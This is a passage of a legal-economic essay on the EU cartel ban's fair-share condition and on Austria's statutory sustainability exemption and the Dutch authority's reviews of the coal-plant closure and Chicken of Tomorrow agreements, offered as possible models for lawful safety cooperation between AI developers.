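# Austrian, Dutch and Greek exemptions for sustainability agreements as models for AI safety cooperation

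## The EU cartel ban and the rule that consumers must get a fair share

The European Union's cartel ban prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition between them. An agreement can be exempt, but one condition is that the people who buy the products concerned get a fair share of its benefits. That condition is hard to meet when the benefits go to the public at large, as when manufacturers agree to give up a polluting process. Three member states have loosened the ban for such agreements: Austria by statute, the Netherlands by a published enforcement policy, and Greece by letters in which its authority undertakes not to act and by a supervised trial scheme. Some rival developers of artificial intelligence now want to agree on safety, and the same ban may prevent them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei,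 who heads the developer Anthropic, wants an antitrust waiver for this purpose, and Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks such coordination could raise issues under the EU ban. The question is whether any of the three national designs would let developers cooperate on safety lawfully.

### What the ban prohibits

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the restriction of competition "as their object or effect". No signed contract is needed. The ban also covers decisions by trade associations and concerted practices, in which companies reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competition. The treaty's list of typical cases begins with price fixing, followed by agreements that "limit or control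 production, markets, technical development, or investment". That phrase comes close to describing a pacing agreement, in which AI developers would limit how fast they raise the capabilities of their models.

The words "object or effect" describe two ways of breaking the ban. The fullest official account of the difference is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which explain how the EU's executive and chief competition enforcer judges agreements between competitors. An agreement is a restriction by object if it is so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove any effect on the market. Fixing prices, sharing out customers and limiting output are the usual examples. The category is supposed to be narrow, and an authority must look at an agreement's terms, its aims and its economic and legal setting before putting it there. However, the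 Commission may treat a type of agreement as a restriction by object even if it has never done so before.

For every other agreement, an authority has to show a restriction by effect. It compares the market with how it would have been without the agreement and looks for an appreciable worsening in price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Competitors with a combined market share of 10 per cent or less are normally too small to cause one, but this allowance for size does not apply to restrictions by object.

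An agreement that breaks the ban and does not qualify for the exception is automatically void under Article 101(2), so no party can enforce it in court. Competition authorities can also fine the companies and order them to stop.

### Companies must judge for themselves

Companies that wanted the benefit of the exception used to need advance authorisation from the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) abolished that system from 1 May 2004. Since then, whether an agreement is lawful from the start has depended on whether it meets the conditions of the exception, without any decision being needed. Lawyers call this self-assessment. Companies and their advisers judge whether an agreement meets the conditions, and an authority or a court may later find that they were wrong.

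The Council of the European Union also divided the burden of proof. The authority, or whoever else alleges an infringement, must prove that the agreement restricts competition. The companies must then prove that it meets every condition of the exception. This is difficult for companies planning something new, because formal reassurance is hard to get. The Commission can declare by decision that the ban does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative and where the EU's public interest requires it. National authorities can at most decide that they see no grounds for action. Companies can ask the Commission for informal guidance on novel or unresolved questions, but this gives them much less assurance than the old authorisation did. The Commission is revising the regulation, and MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) describes the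 review as one of the authorities' procedural and fining powers.

### The four exemption conditions

Article 101(3) contains the exception. It has four conditions, and a restrictive agreement must meet all of them.

The agreement must produce a benefit, by improving the production or distribution of goods or by promoting technical or economic progress. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include cleaner technology and sturdier infrastructure, but it requires evidence. Competitors who claim their agreement will reduce water pollution have to explain how and estimate by how much.

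Consumers must get a fair share of that benefit. "Consumers" means all direct and indirect customers for the products the agreement covers, including a factory that buys an input. They get a fair share if, taken together, they end up no worse off than before. Suppose detergent makers agree to sell only concentrate in small bottles. Shoppers lose a choice, but the makers save on materials, transport and storage, and can compensate shoppers by passing on enough of the savings through lower prices.

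The agreement may contain only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit. If companies create a label for sustainable goods and also agree not to sell anything without it, they have to show why the label alone would not have been enough. An agreement to do what the law already requires of each company will usually fail this condition. An agreement may pass if it goes substantially further than the law, or if it reaches the same goal faster or more cheaply where the law leaves room for that.

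Finally, the agreement may not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. An industry-wide agreement to give up a polluting technology can satisfy this condition as long as the manufacturers still compete on price or quality. The European Commission also accepts a temporary loss of competition if it does not affect how competition develops afterwards.

### Buyers pay and everyone benefits

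The fair-share condition causes most of the trouble for sustainability agreements, which are agreements between companies that pursue an environmental or, on wider definitions, a social objective. Companies want such agreements because a manufacturer that switches alone to a cleaner and more expensive process loses customers to rivals that do not. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, point out that the law makes this worse, because a company that coordinates with competitors to phase out a dirty input risks liability, while one that undercuts greener rivals with a cheaper and dirtier product generally does not. An agreement removes the disadvantage of moving first because all the companies switch together. But it also raises the price for everyone who buys the product, while the benefit of cleaner air is shared with people who don't buy it.

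The fair-share condition counts only benefits to people who buy the product. It excludes out-of-market benefits, which go to people who do not buy it, because they do not compensate the buyers. Many environmental benefits also arrive years after the price rise, and as Galli and Santoni put it, the choice may be between the consumers of today and those of tomorrow.

This example and its figures are invented. A country has 4 million households, and 200,000 of them buy a wood-burning stove each year. All the stove makers agree to stop selling models without a soot filter. The filter adds €100 to the price of a stove and makes it burn slightly less wood, which saves the buyer €20 over the life of the stove. The cleaner air from one year's sales is worth €60 million, spread evenly over the country, or €15 per household. Assume that the higher price puts off no buyers and that the agreement meets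 the other three conditions.

| | Per buyer | All 200,000 buyers | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | −€100 | −€20 million | −€20 million |
| Wood saved | +€20 | +€4 million | +€4 million |
| Cleaner air | +€15 | +€3 million | +€60 million |
| Balance | −€65 | −€13 million | +€44 million |

The agreement fails by €13 million if only the buyers' share of the benefit counts, but the same agreement passes by €44 million if the whole country's benefit counts.

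The two tests can require very different amounts of benefit. Let *n* be the number of buyers, *N* the number of households that benefit, *c* the price rise, *u* the saving to each buyer and *B* the total value of the cleaner air. The buyers break even when *nu* + (*n*/*N*)*B* = *nc*, so *B* must be at least *N*(*c* − *u*), here €320 million. The country breaks even when *nu* + *B* = *nc*, so *B* must be at least *n*(*c* − *u*), here €16 million. The first threshold is *N*/*n* times the second, here twenty times. If every household bought the product, the two thresholds would be equal. For greenhouse gases, *N* is roughly the population of the world, so an agreement in one country has almost no chance of passing the buyers' test unless the buyers gain in some other way.

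### Three kinds of benefit in the Commission's 2023 Guidelines

The Commission addresses this difficulty in a chapter on sustainability agreements in the same Guidelines, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July 2023 and are the common baseline from which the national models depart. The chapter defines sustainability broadly, including human rights, living incomes and animal welfare as well as climate and pollution. The fair-share condition still applies, so buyers as a group must end up no worse off. The chapter sets out three kinds of benefit to buyers that companies may count towards this condition, alone or in combination.

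Individual use value is the ordinary kind of benefit, in which the buyer gets a better or cheaper product. Examples are vegetables that taste better because the grower used organic fertiliser and goods that last longer because they contain less plastic. The €20 of wood saved in the stove example is also individual use value.

Individual non-use value is what buyers gain from knowing that their purchase does less harm to others. For example, some people pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood, although it is no better as furniture. The European Commission treats this as a form of quality and accepts surveys of what buyers are willing to pay for it. It is wary of these surveys because people's stated preferences often differ from what they do in a shop, and it warns companies against projecting their own preferences onto their customers. Suppose a sound survey found that stove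 buyers would pay €25 to protect other people's lungs. The shortfall per buyer would drop from €65 to €40, and the agreement would still fail the fair-share test.

Collective benefits arise whether or not the buyer cares about them, and they reach a wider part of society. They matter most for the argument because out-of-market benefits might count under this heading. The European Commission counts them only as far as the buyers themselves enjoy them. Companies have to describe the benefits and show that they have occurred or are likely to, define who receives them, show that the buyers substantially overlap with the recipients or form part of them, and show that the buyers' share, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to the buyers. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the air of the cities they drive in, so they overlap with the recipients. People who buy clothes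 made from sustainably grown cotton mostly live far from the fields where the water and soil improve, so the benefit can count only through what they are willing to pay for it.

Stove buyers would probably meet the overlap requirement, since they live in the country whose air improves, although the Commission adds that a substantial overlap is less likely when the benefit is spread over a large section of society. Meeting the requirement would allow only the buyers' own €15 to be counted, not the other households' €57 million.

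Benefits that come late must be larger to make up for buyers' losses in the meantime, and companies must discount the value of future benefits. An agreement also usually has to cover much of the market to produce collective benefits. If only two of ten washing machine makers abandon their polluting models, customers can still buy such models from the other eight. Where no figures exist, companies can use other evidence that shows a clear positive effect on buyers. The European Commission concedes that it still has little experience measuring collective benefits.

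The Commission's main worked example is also about washing machines. All the producers agree to phase out, within two years, the models in the three worst energy classes, which make up about 35 per cent of sales. Someone who would have bought one of them now pays at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers this in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, the great majority do so within four years, and the remaining machines last at least five years. The Commission thinks this agreement is likely to qualify for an exemption. It also counts the reduction in pollution, because the overwhelming majority of the population own washing machines, but it excludes any pollution already dealt with by other instruments such as the EU's emissions trading system.

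The example is convenient because savings on their bills alone leave the buyers better off, so the collective benefit does not affect the outcome. It offers little guidance on a case like the stoves, where the buyers lose money and the cleaner air would have to make up the difference.

### Agreements that need no exemption

Companies would much rather not have to meet the four conditions, and the European Commission describes several ways to stay outside the ban. Agreements whose only aim is to comply with precise requirements of a binding international treaty, such as a ban on child labour, generally fall outside the cartel ban. So do agreements about companies' internal conduct (such as office temperatures), databases of suppliers that leave each company free to buy where it likes, and public information campaigns.

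For agreements on common sustainability standards the Commission offers what it calls a soft safe harbour. A standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets six conditions, all of them together:

1. The procedure for developing it is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that do not want to join are under no obligation, direct or indirect, to comply.
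3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard but stay free to apply a higher one.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively requires.
5. Access to the result is effective and non-discriminatory, including for companies that want to join later.
6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20 per cent of any market it affects.

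An agreement can meet the last condition through either its small effect on prices or its members' small market shares. In one of the Commission's examples, all the makers of breakfast cereal agree to cut the excess packaging of their boxes from about 15 per cent to at most 3 per cent. They cover the entire market, but the agreement meets the condition because the wholesale price falls by about 0.5 per cent. In another, traders set up a fair-trade label for tropical fruit. Their fruit costs more, but the agreement meets the condition because their market shares run from 12 per cent for pineapples to 20 per cent for mangoes. An industry-wide standard that raises prices noticeably, such as the stove agreement, does not meet the condition either way. Agreements outside the safe harbour are not presumed illegal, but they must be assessed individually.

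The harbour is also "soft" because the Commission and national authorities can still intervene against a standard inside it if the standard appreciably restricts competition. It covers only standards, and agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned fall outside the Commission's definition of a standard and need individual assessment. If companies can substantiate that sustainability is the main object of their agreement, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is a restriction by object, an authority has to examine its effects. This does not help companies that use the sustainability label to disguise price fixing or a limit on output or innovation. The Commission also treats an agreement between competitors to limit technological development to the legal minimum as a restriction by object, and refers to its Car Emissions decision of 8 July 2021. Anyone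 drafting a pacing agreement would have to explain why that decision does not apply.

Companies that sign an agreement because a ministry encouraged it are still subject to the ban. But they are not liable if public authorities required them to conclude the agreement or reinforced its effect.

The Commission intended its Guidelines to make cooperation easier, and on some points they do. But a partner at the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis wrote in a column for PYMNTS (2023) that some companies had publicly said they felt discouraged from any sustainability project with competitors. The partner thought the mixed signals might have much to do with the framework the Commission used to assess such agreements.

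## Austria's 2021 statute

Austria eased the fair-share condition by adding one sentence to its competition statute. If an agreement's benefits contribute substantially to a green economy, the law treats consumers as having received their fair share, even when the product's buyers end up worse off. This is called a deeming clause because it requires courts and authorities to treat a condition as met.

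### How the clause entered the Cartel Act

Section 1 of the *Federal Cartel Act 2005* (2005) bans cartels in nearly the same words as Article 101(1), and section 2(1) repeats the four exemption conditions. Austria amended the Act in 2021 to implement an EU directive that strengthens national competition authorities. The legislator added the sustainability clause on its own initiative, and it took effect on 10 September 2021. No other member state had a similar clause at the time, according to the *Leitlinien zur Anwendung von § 2 Abs 1 KartG auf Nachhaltigkeitskooperationen* (2022), the guidelines of the Federal Competition Authority (Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, or BWB) on how it applies the clause.

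Austria set out the legislator's reasons in November 2021, in a note for the OECD's *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021). The legislator argued that an ecologically sustainable economy always benefits the general public, although some benefits reach only future generations, and that buyers of the product benefit too because they are part of the public. This shows that buyers gain something, but not that they gain enough to make up for a higher price. The stove buyers in the earlier example get €15 of cleaner air and are still €65 worse off. Parliament in effect decided that buyers may bear such a loss when the environment gains enough. It also hoped to contribute to the EU debate, as the European Commission was revising its Guidelines.

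Eight economists at Austrian universities and research institutes asked parliament to delete the clause. In *Ökonomische Stellungnahme zum KaWeRÄG 2021*, Gugler, Hackl and colleagues (2021) cited research suggesting that companies invest more in environmental protection when competition is stronger, because the investment gives them an advantage over rivals. They argued that governments should tackle pollution directly, for example with a carbon tax, and should never accept a cartel's cut in output as environmental protection. They also expected companies to use green arguments as a cover for collusion. As evidence, they cited a study finding that joint research between competitors makes price collusion more likely, and the Commission's case against car makers for agreeing to delay exhaust-cleaning technology.

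In its comments on the draft law, BWB also doubted that an exemption would help the environment, and said it would have preferred to give priority to prosecuting agreements that harm the environment.

The economists' case for a tax is convincing if the state is willing to impose one, but their statement does not consider what happens if it isn't. The alternative to an agreement between companies may then be no improvement. Their warning about cuts in output applies less to the clause as enacted, because Austria told the OECD that agreements on prices, quantities and territories generally cannot qualify for the exemption.

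The legislature may have tightened the clause after the consultation. Gugler and colleagues paraphrased the draft as covering improvements that contribute to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy, but the enacted clause requires the benefits to contribute "substantially".

### What the clause changes

The consolidated text in force since 24 April 2026 still contains the clause. Only the German text is authentic. In the English translation, consumers "shall also be deemed to enjoy a fair share of the benefits" from better production, better distribution or technical and economic advances "if those benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy".

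The word "also" means that the statute adds a second way to meet the fair-share condition and keeps the ordinary one, in which companies show that their buyers are no worse off. The BWB lets the parties to a purely Austrian agreement choose whichever is easier to prove.

Because the fair share is "deemed", an authority cannot rebut it by showing that buyers lost money. The German wording is even more direct than the translation. Consumers "sind auch dann angemessen beteiligt", meaning that they *do* have a fair share in this case too. BWB calls this a legal fiction, and *New Draft Sustainability Guidelines for the New Austrian Sustainability Exemption* (Gassler, 2022) calls it an irrefutable presumption. BWB used the weaker word "presumed" in an English summary of its draft guidelines, but the statute does not provide for evidence to the contrary. To contest the exemption, an authority has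 to argue that the benefits are not real, not ecological or not substantial, or that the agreement fails another condition.

"Contribute substantially" is the least precise part of the clause. The clause does not mention the buyers' loss, so a literal reader could consider only whether the environmental benefit is large. The explanatory notes to the bill, however, are based on the assumption that this benefit is weighed against the restriction of competition. BWB turns this weighing into an exact threshold by requiring the benefit to make up fully for the harm. That is a sensible reading, but a court does not have to follow it.

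The phrase "ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral" restricts the clause to environmental benefits. The BWB regards climate neutrality as one aspect of ecological sustainability, so "climate-neutral" mainly adds emphasis. The word "economy" covers the different stages of production as well as the qualities of the finished product or service.

The clause replaces only the fair-share condition, and the other three apply in full. The agreement must still improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress. Lawyers could dispute whether a purely environmental gain meets this condition, since the statute is worded in economic terms. Austria told the OECD that the contribution to sustainability can itself be the improvement and that companies need not show a further economic gain. The bill's explanatory notes give as examples wastewater filters in a factory, shared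 deliveries that reduce transport, and cars that emit less carbon dioxide.

The restriction must also be indispensable. The explanatory notes mention an agreement to switch to compressed packaging, which the legislator thought could not succeed against ordinary packaging if companies introduced it individually. The agreement must not eliminate competition either. Transport companies may agree to switch to a cleaner fuel, for example, but they may not agree on ticket prices or on who serves which route.

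Section 2 does not expressly assign the burden of proof, whereas the same Act's rule on market dominance requires a company with a 30 per cent share to prove that it is not dominant. BWB expects companies to show the gain, the need for the restriction and the ecological contribution, which matches the EU rule that companies must prove every condition of the exception. The clause therefore relieves companies only of proving that their own customers are compensated, and they must still prove the other conditions, including that the ecological contribution is substantial.

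### The guidelines of 2022

The explanatory notes suggested that BWB publish guidelines. BWB released a draft for consultation in June 2022 and the final version in September. The guidelines do not bind the courts or the Federal Cartel Prosecutor, who represents the public interest in cartel proceedings alongside BWB.

Under the guidelines, the clause does not cover agreements that pursue only social aims. BWB accepts that sustainable development in the wide sense has a social side, but parliament wrote only ecological sustainability and climate neutrality into the Act. Companies that want to agree on labour standards or animal welfare have to compensate their buyers under the ordinary test. The clause also does not apply if an agreement can affect trade between member states, because EU law then applies and national law may not lead to a different result. BWB warns that agreements covering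 all or a substantial part of Austria can have this effect.

Companies should check whether they need an exemption before they turn to the deeming clause. BWB's examples of agreements that normally do not restrict competition follow the Commission's: rules on internal conduct, open lists of suppliers, awareness campaigns and voluntary standards. These agreements do not illustrate the deeming clause because they do not need it.

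An agreement that does restrict competition must meet five conditions. The BWB splits the fair-share condition into two, asking whether the gain is ecological and whether it is substantial. The clause left the other three conditions unchanged.

The agreement must first produce a gain, which BWB defines as a better use of scarce resources that increases the welfare of society as a whole. A gain can be a cost saving, an innovation or a reduction in environmental damage, but not a transfer of money from buyers to producers. Companies may count benefits that arise only for later generations, for instance where the agreement prevents irreversible damage, but they must generally be able to say when the benefits will arrive. Gassler noticed that the draft did not specify whether companies should discount such late benefits, or at what rate. This matters for climate projects because a high discount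 rate can reduce a benefit fifty years away to almost nothing.

BWB then checks whether the restrictions are indispensable, before it looks at any environmental evidence. This order saves work because an agreement that is stricter than necessary is illegal whatever its environmental benefit. Companies cannot count improvements that would have happened under competition anyway or that merely fulfil a legal duty. They can pass the test by showing that they could not meet the legal requirements without cooperating, or that the first company to act would be at a serious disadvantage against free-riding rivals. The agreement may last only as long as it takes to achieve the environmental benefit.

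BWB is stricter than the Commission on agreements that only make it cheaper to reach an environmental goal the companies could reach separately. Such agreements cannot use the deeming clause, so the companies must meet the ordinary test and compensate their buyers. Gassler pointed out that the Commission's draft of the time was more generous to these agreements.

The third condition is that the gain contributes to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The accepted fields are climate protection, adaptation to climate change, the circular economy, pollution, biodiversity, and water and marine resources. The benefit can arise on any market, including outside Austria. Companies have to explain which field the agreement serves, what it will achieve, how and by when. They also have to show that it does no significant harm in another field. An agreement that cuts emissions but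 seriously damages a river, for instance, does not qualify, even if the climate benefit is larger than the damage.

The contribution must then be substantial. BWB weighs benefits against harm at this step, instead of under the fair-share condition as is usual, and requires the ecological gains to fully compensate for the negative effects on competition. It intended this to protect against greenwashing, where companies restrict competition for an insignificant environmental gain. It weighs benefits and harm for society as a whole. As Gassler explains, customers on the affected market need not receive even partial compensation.

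In the stove example, the cleaner air must therefore be worth at least *n*(*c* − *u*), or €16 million, instead of *N*(*c* − *u*), or €320 million. The clause changes whose benefits count, but on BWB's reading companies must still meet this lower threshold.

If BWB's definition of a gain also applies to this weighing, companies could raise their margins under a green agreement without weakening their case on this condition. Suppose a price rises by €100 although the cleaner process costs only €70. The other €30 moves from buyers to producers and cancels out for society as a whole, so only the €70 and the loss from people who stop buying would count as harm. An authority could still object that the extra €30 was not indispensable.

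Finally, some competition must remain, however large the benefit. According to Gassler, this condition may be met under the draft if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important point, or if companies outside the agreement provide enough competition.

### What evidence BWB accepts

The environmental gain must be objective, concrete and verifiable, so a general claim that an agreement is good for the environment is not enough. Companies may need to express the gain in money, but the BWB does not always require an exact figure. The draft guidelines allowed companies to argue the point in words if it was clear from the start that the environmental benefit outweighed the harm to competition, but required calculations otherwise.

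According to Wolf-Posch in *Sustainability and Competition Global Practice Guide*, the draft allowed companies to use the methods of environmental economics in their calculations, but they had to state the method, assumptions and results openly. Existing studies and simple calculations could be enough in some cases, while others required a study of the particular agreement, possibly with a consumer survey. Companies were to state contributions to climate neutrality as tonnes of carbon dioxide saved, converting other greenhouse gases such as methane into the same unit. The data had to be recent and come from a representative sample, and companies could not rely on their own impression of what the public or their customers wanted.

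These standards are demanding for small firms, for whom a study may cost more than the agreement is worth. But they are reasonable for a rule that lets companies impose a loss on their customers, and the option to argue in words rather than figures makes them easier to meet where the case is obvious.

### What contact with the authority is possible

Companies that remain unsure can contact BWB's legal department, and should do so well before they put the agreement into practice. If the facts are clear enough, BWB can give an informal opinion under section 2(5) of the Competition Act, based on the documents submitted. It normally consults the Federal Cartel Prosecutor first, which is useful because the two are the official parties to cartel proceedings.

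The opinion may no longer hold if circumstances change, and it does not bind other authorities or any court in Austria or the EU. A customer who sued for damages could therefore still ask a court to find the agreement unlawful.

Section 3 of the *Federal Cartel Act 2005* allows the Minister of Justice, in agreement with the economy minister, to issue a regulation exempting whole categories of agreements covered by section 2(1). Companies in such a category could rely on a legal rule instead of an authority's view.

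### No known use

There is no known case in which companies publicly relied on the deeming clause, BWB issued an opinion under it, or the Cartel Court applied it. Austria told the OECD in November 2021 that it had no practical experience to report. BWB asked for example cases in its 2022 consultation and received too few to illustrate the clause. The participants it thanked for joining talks or the consultation included ministries, lawyers, professors, and the chambers that represent workers, farmers and businesses, but only one manufacturer, Henkel. Wolf-Posch knew of no Austrian precedents in September 2022. BWB wrote in *AFCA publishes final guidelines on sustainability agreements for companies* that it "remains to be seen" for which agreements the guidelines would be relevant.

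There are no published cases, but some companies may have used the clause, because they assess their agreements themselves and do not have to notify them.

The Green Finance Alliance looked like a natural candidate for the exemption, and it shows how narrow the clause is. In this Austrian climate ministry initiative, banks, insurers and pension funds commit to aligning their portfolios with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. Membership is voluntary, but the commitments are binding and include leaving coal, oil and gas. In 2024 the alliance had eleven members, among them UniCredit Bank Austria and the insurer UNIQA. The ministry commissioned a legal opinion, E+H Rechtsanwälte's *Kartellrechtliche Beurteilung der "Green Finance Alliance"* (2024), which explains that the clause does not apply where an agreement can affect trade between member states, and that a cartel covering a whole member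 state is by nature capable of doing so. The opinion assesses the commitments to leave fossil fuels under EU rules, including the Commission's soft safe harbour and the ordinary exception in Article 101(3).

Many small agreements do not need the clause. Section 2(2) of the Act already exempts competitors with a combined market share of up to 10 per cent, as long as they do not aim to fix prices, restrict output or share markets. It also exempts many agreements between farmers. The clause is therefore useful mainly for regional or local agreements between companies that are large in their own market but too small to affect trade with other countries. An agreement between the bus companies of one Alpine valley to buy electric buses might fit. Such projects exist, but companies of that size are the least able to pay for legal advice and environmental studies.

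The critics have therefore been right so far about the need for the clause, but not for the reason the economists gave. The economists feared that companies would abuse it, and there is no record of any company using it. Zelger (2022), in *The new sustainability exemption according to § 2(1) Austrian Cartel Act*, asked in her subtitle whether it was a "European spearhead or born to fail", and called it arguably a "bold decision" in view of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how national competition law relates to Article 101. Gassler welcomed counting benefits to the whole of society but doubted that this would often matter in practice. He thought that people who want the EU to give such benefits more weight could point to the Austrian clause as a model.

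## The Dutch policy rule and the agreements the authority has reviewed

The Netherlands has loosened the cartel ban without a deeming clause. Section 6 of the Dutch Competition Act repeats the EU's ban and the four exemption conditions. The competition authority, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), has announced which sustainability agreements it will not act against, and it gives companies its view of a plan on request. It adopted this policy after rejecting two prominent agreements, one to close coal-fired power stations and one to slightly improve the welfare of chickens.

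### The plan to close five coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed the Energy Agreement, a national plan for cleaner energy. As part of the agreement, the power companies promised to close five 1980s coal-fired plants early. According to a government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications, the signatories made this promise conditional on a review by ACM. The companies' trade association, Energie-Nederland, requested the review.

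ACM answered the same month in *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*. The plants belonged to Essent, Delta, E.on and GdF and made up about 10 per cent of Dutch generating capacity. Power systems generally use the cheapest plants first, so closing these five would bring more expensive ones into use sooner and raise the price. ACM therefore thought the cartel ban probably applied. This is the Dutch case most like a pacing agreement, because rivals wanted to jointly limit what each could produce.

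Energie-Nederland argued that the companies had only 7 per cent of a north-west European market, that the country had far too many power plants, and that the plants earned little. ACM replied that electricity markets were still national and that its calculations showed a price rise even after accounting for the excess capacity.

The energy research institute ECN calculated the effects of the closures for ACM. Two of the plants would have closed a year later anyway and the other three by 2022, so the closures would have brought benefits only from 2016 to 2021. ACM valued the avoided pollution with shadow prices, which assign a monetary value to things that have no market price. National ceilings applied to nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so cutting these emissions at the power plants would save the country the cost of cutting them elsewhere. Fine dust had no ceiling, so ACM used an estimate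 of the damage it does to people's health.

| Pollutant | Avoided per year | Value per kg | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine dust | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The cleaner air would be worth about €30 million a year. But ECN expected the wholesale price of electricity to rise by about 0.9 per cent, which would cost Dutch users about €75 million a year. Over the six years, users would pay about €450 million for cleaner air worth about €180 million.

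The closures would also have cut carbon dioxide by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but ACM gave this reduction almost no weight. Power companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit and can sell any they do not use. ACM assumed that other companies in the EU's emissions trading system would buy the unused allowances and emit the same amount elsewhere. If total emissions had fallen by the full 4.7 million tonnes and ACM had counted all of it, a value of slightly under €10 per tonne would have closed the gap of €45 million a year.

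The agreement failed because the benefit was too small once ACM had left out the carbon dioxide. A more generous reading of the fair-share condition would not have saved it, although the case is often described as a failure of that condition. ACM valued the cleaner air for Dutch society as a whole, and nearly everyone in the Netherlands uses electricity, so in the terms of the stove example, *n* was almost as large as *N*.

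Energie-Nederland also argued that the companies would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. Its consultants, Ecorys, added that a higher electricity price would save €18 million a year in subsidies for wind and solar power. ACM found no direct causal link between the closures and these benefits, and the subsidy saving would not have covered the shortfall anyway. The companies also disputed the fuel prices and closing dates in the model. ACM answered that such uncertainty could either help or hurt their argument, and that companies relying on the exception have to prove their case.

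Critics said that ACM should have assessed the whole Energy Agreement and had underestimated the benefits. In ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, a member of its board replied that ACM had not carried out a full social cost-benefit analysis and had given no opinion on whether the closures were socially desirable. ACM's analysis had no formal status, but according to the government letter, the signatories accepted ACM's conditions and began looking for an alternative.

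### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013 Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a minimum standard for chicken meat called the Chicken of Tomorrow (Kip van Morgen). From 2020 the supermarkets would no longer sell ordinary chicken. The new birds would be a slower-growing breed, live for 45 days instead of 40, and be kept at 19 per square metre instead of 21. They would have straw and at least six hours of uninterrupted darkness, and the farmers would use fewer antibiotics and emit less ammonia and fine dust. Supermarkets could still sell chicken that met a higher standard, such as organic chicken. The standard did not apply to butchers, market traders or exports.

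ACM analysed the agreement on its own initiative to show companies how to assess such plans. The participating supermarkets sold about 95 per cent of all chicken bought by Dutch consumers, who would lose the choice of the cheapest kind. ACM concluded that this restricted competition. Because the Netherlands imports much of its chicken and the agreement covered the whole country, the EU ban applied as well as the Dutch one. A similar Austrian agreement could not have used the deeming clause, because it would have affected trade and because animal welfare is a social aim.

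Peter van Horne, a poultry economist at the agricultural research institute LEI, estimated that the new standard would raise costs by 22.2 cents per kilogram of live chicken. Fillet makes up 16 per cent of a live bird's weight, and supermarkets sell 95 per cent of the fillet. Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, therefore divided 22.2 cents by 0.16 and then by 0.95, which gives about €1.46 per kilogram of fillet. The economists, from ACM and the research institute CentERdata, assumed that shoppers would pay the full increase.

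To estimate the benefit, the economists needed to know what shoppers would pay for a better life for chickens. People often give unrealistic answers when asked this directly, so the survey presented pairs of imaginary chickens and asked respondents which one they would buy, if either. The chickens differed in seven respects:

- how long they lived
- whether they could go outdoors
- how much space they had
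- whether stunning before slaughter was certain to work
- how many other people bought them
- whether the market, a collective agreement or the government looked after their welfare
- price

Each respondent answered 15 such questions. Over 1,600 consumers took part, according to *Valuing Sustainability?*, a commentary on the competition blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer.

The economists then fitted a model in which each chicken has a score,

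*V* = β₀ + β₁ × lifetime + β₂ × outdoor access + β₃ × space + … + β₈ × price,

and a shopper tends to choose the one with the higher score, apart from a random element. The value of a feature in money is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. To take invented numbers, if an extra day of life adds 0.02 to the score and an extra euro takes away 0.4, shoppers value the day at 5 cents. The options in the survey were lifetimes of 40, 60 and 80 days and densities of 10, 15 and 20 birds per square metre. Mulder and colleagues treated lifetime and space as continuous, so the model could also give values for the 45 days and 19 birds of the actual plan.

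Shoppers valued the plan's welfare improvements at 68 cents per kilogram of fillet and its environmental measures at 14 cents. The health benefit added nothing, because the sector was going to meet its target for reducing antibiotics anyway. The total was 82 cents, against a cost of €1.46. ACM concluded that the agreement produced no net benefit for consumers, so it seemed to fail the first exemption condition and could not meet the fair-share condition either.

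The low value of the welfare improvements is less surprising given how small they were. More than half of ordinary chickens had moderate to severe trouble walking, and about a third had wounds on their feet, hocks or breast. Welfare experts at Wageningen University expected the new standard to bring a slight improvement at most. In the same survey, shoppers were willing to pay almost €12 more per kilogram for chicken with one star under the Better Life label of the Dutch animal protection society. The actual price difference was smaller, yet few people bought this chicken. ACM took this as a sign that shoppers were poorly informed. Another explanation is that people promise more in surveys than they spend in shops, in which case the estimate of 82 cents was also too high.

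ACM also doubted that the restriction was indispensable. Supermarkets already competed by selling more expensive, more animal-friendly chicken, and better information could increase its sales. ACM chairman Chris Fonteijn said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that he did not believe joint arrangements to remove regular chicken from the shelves were necessary. Finally, ACM questioned whether enough competition would remain, since the butchers, poulterers and market traders outside the agreement had only about 5 per cent of the market.

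### Objections to the chicken analysis

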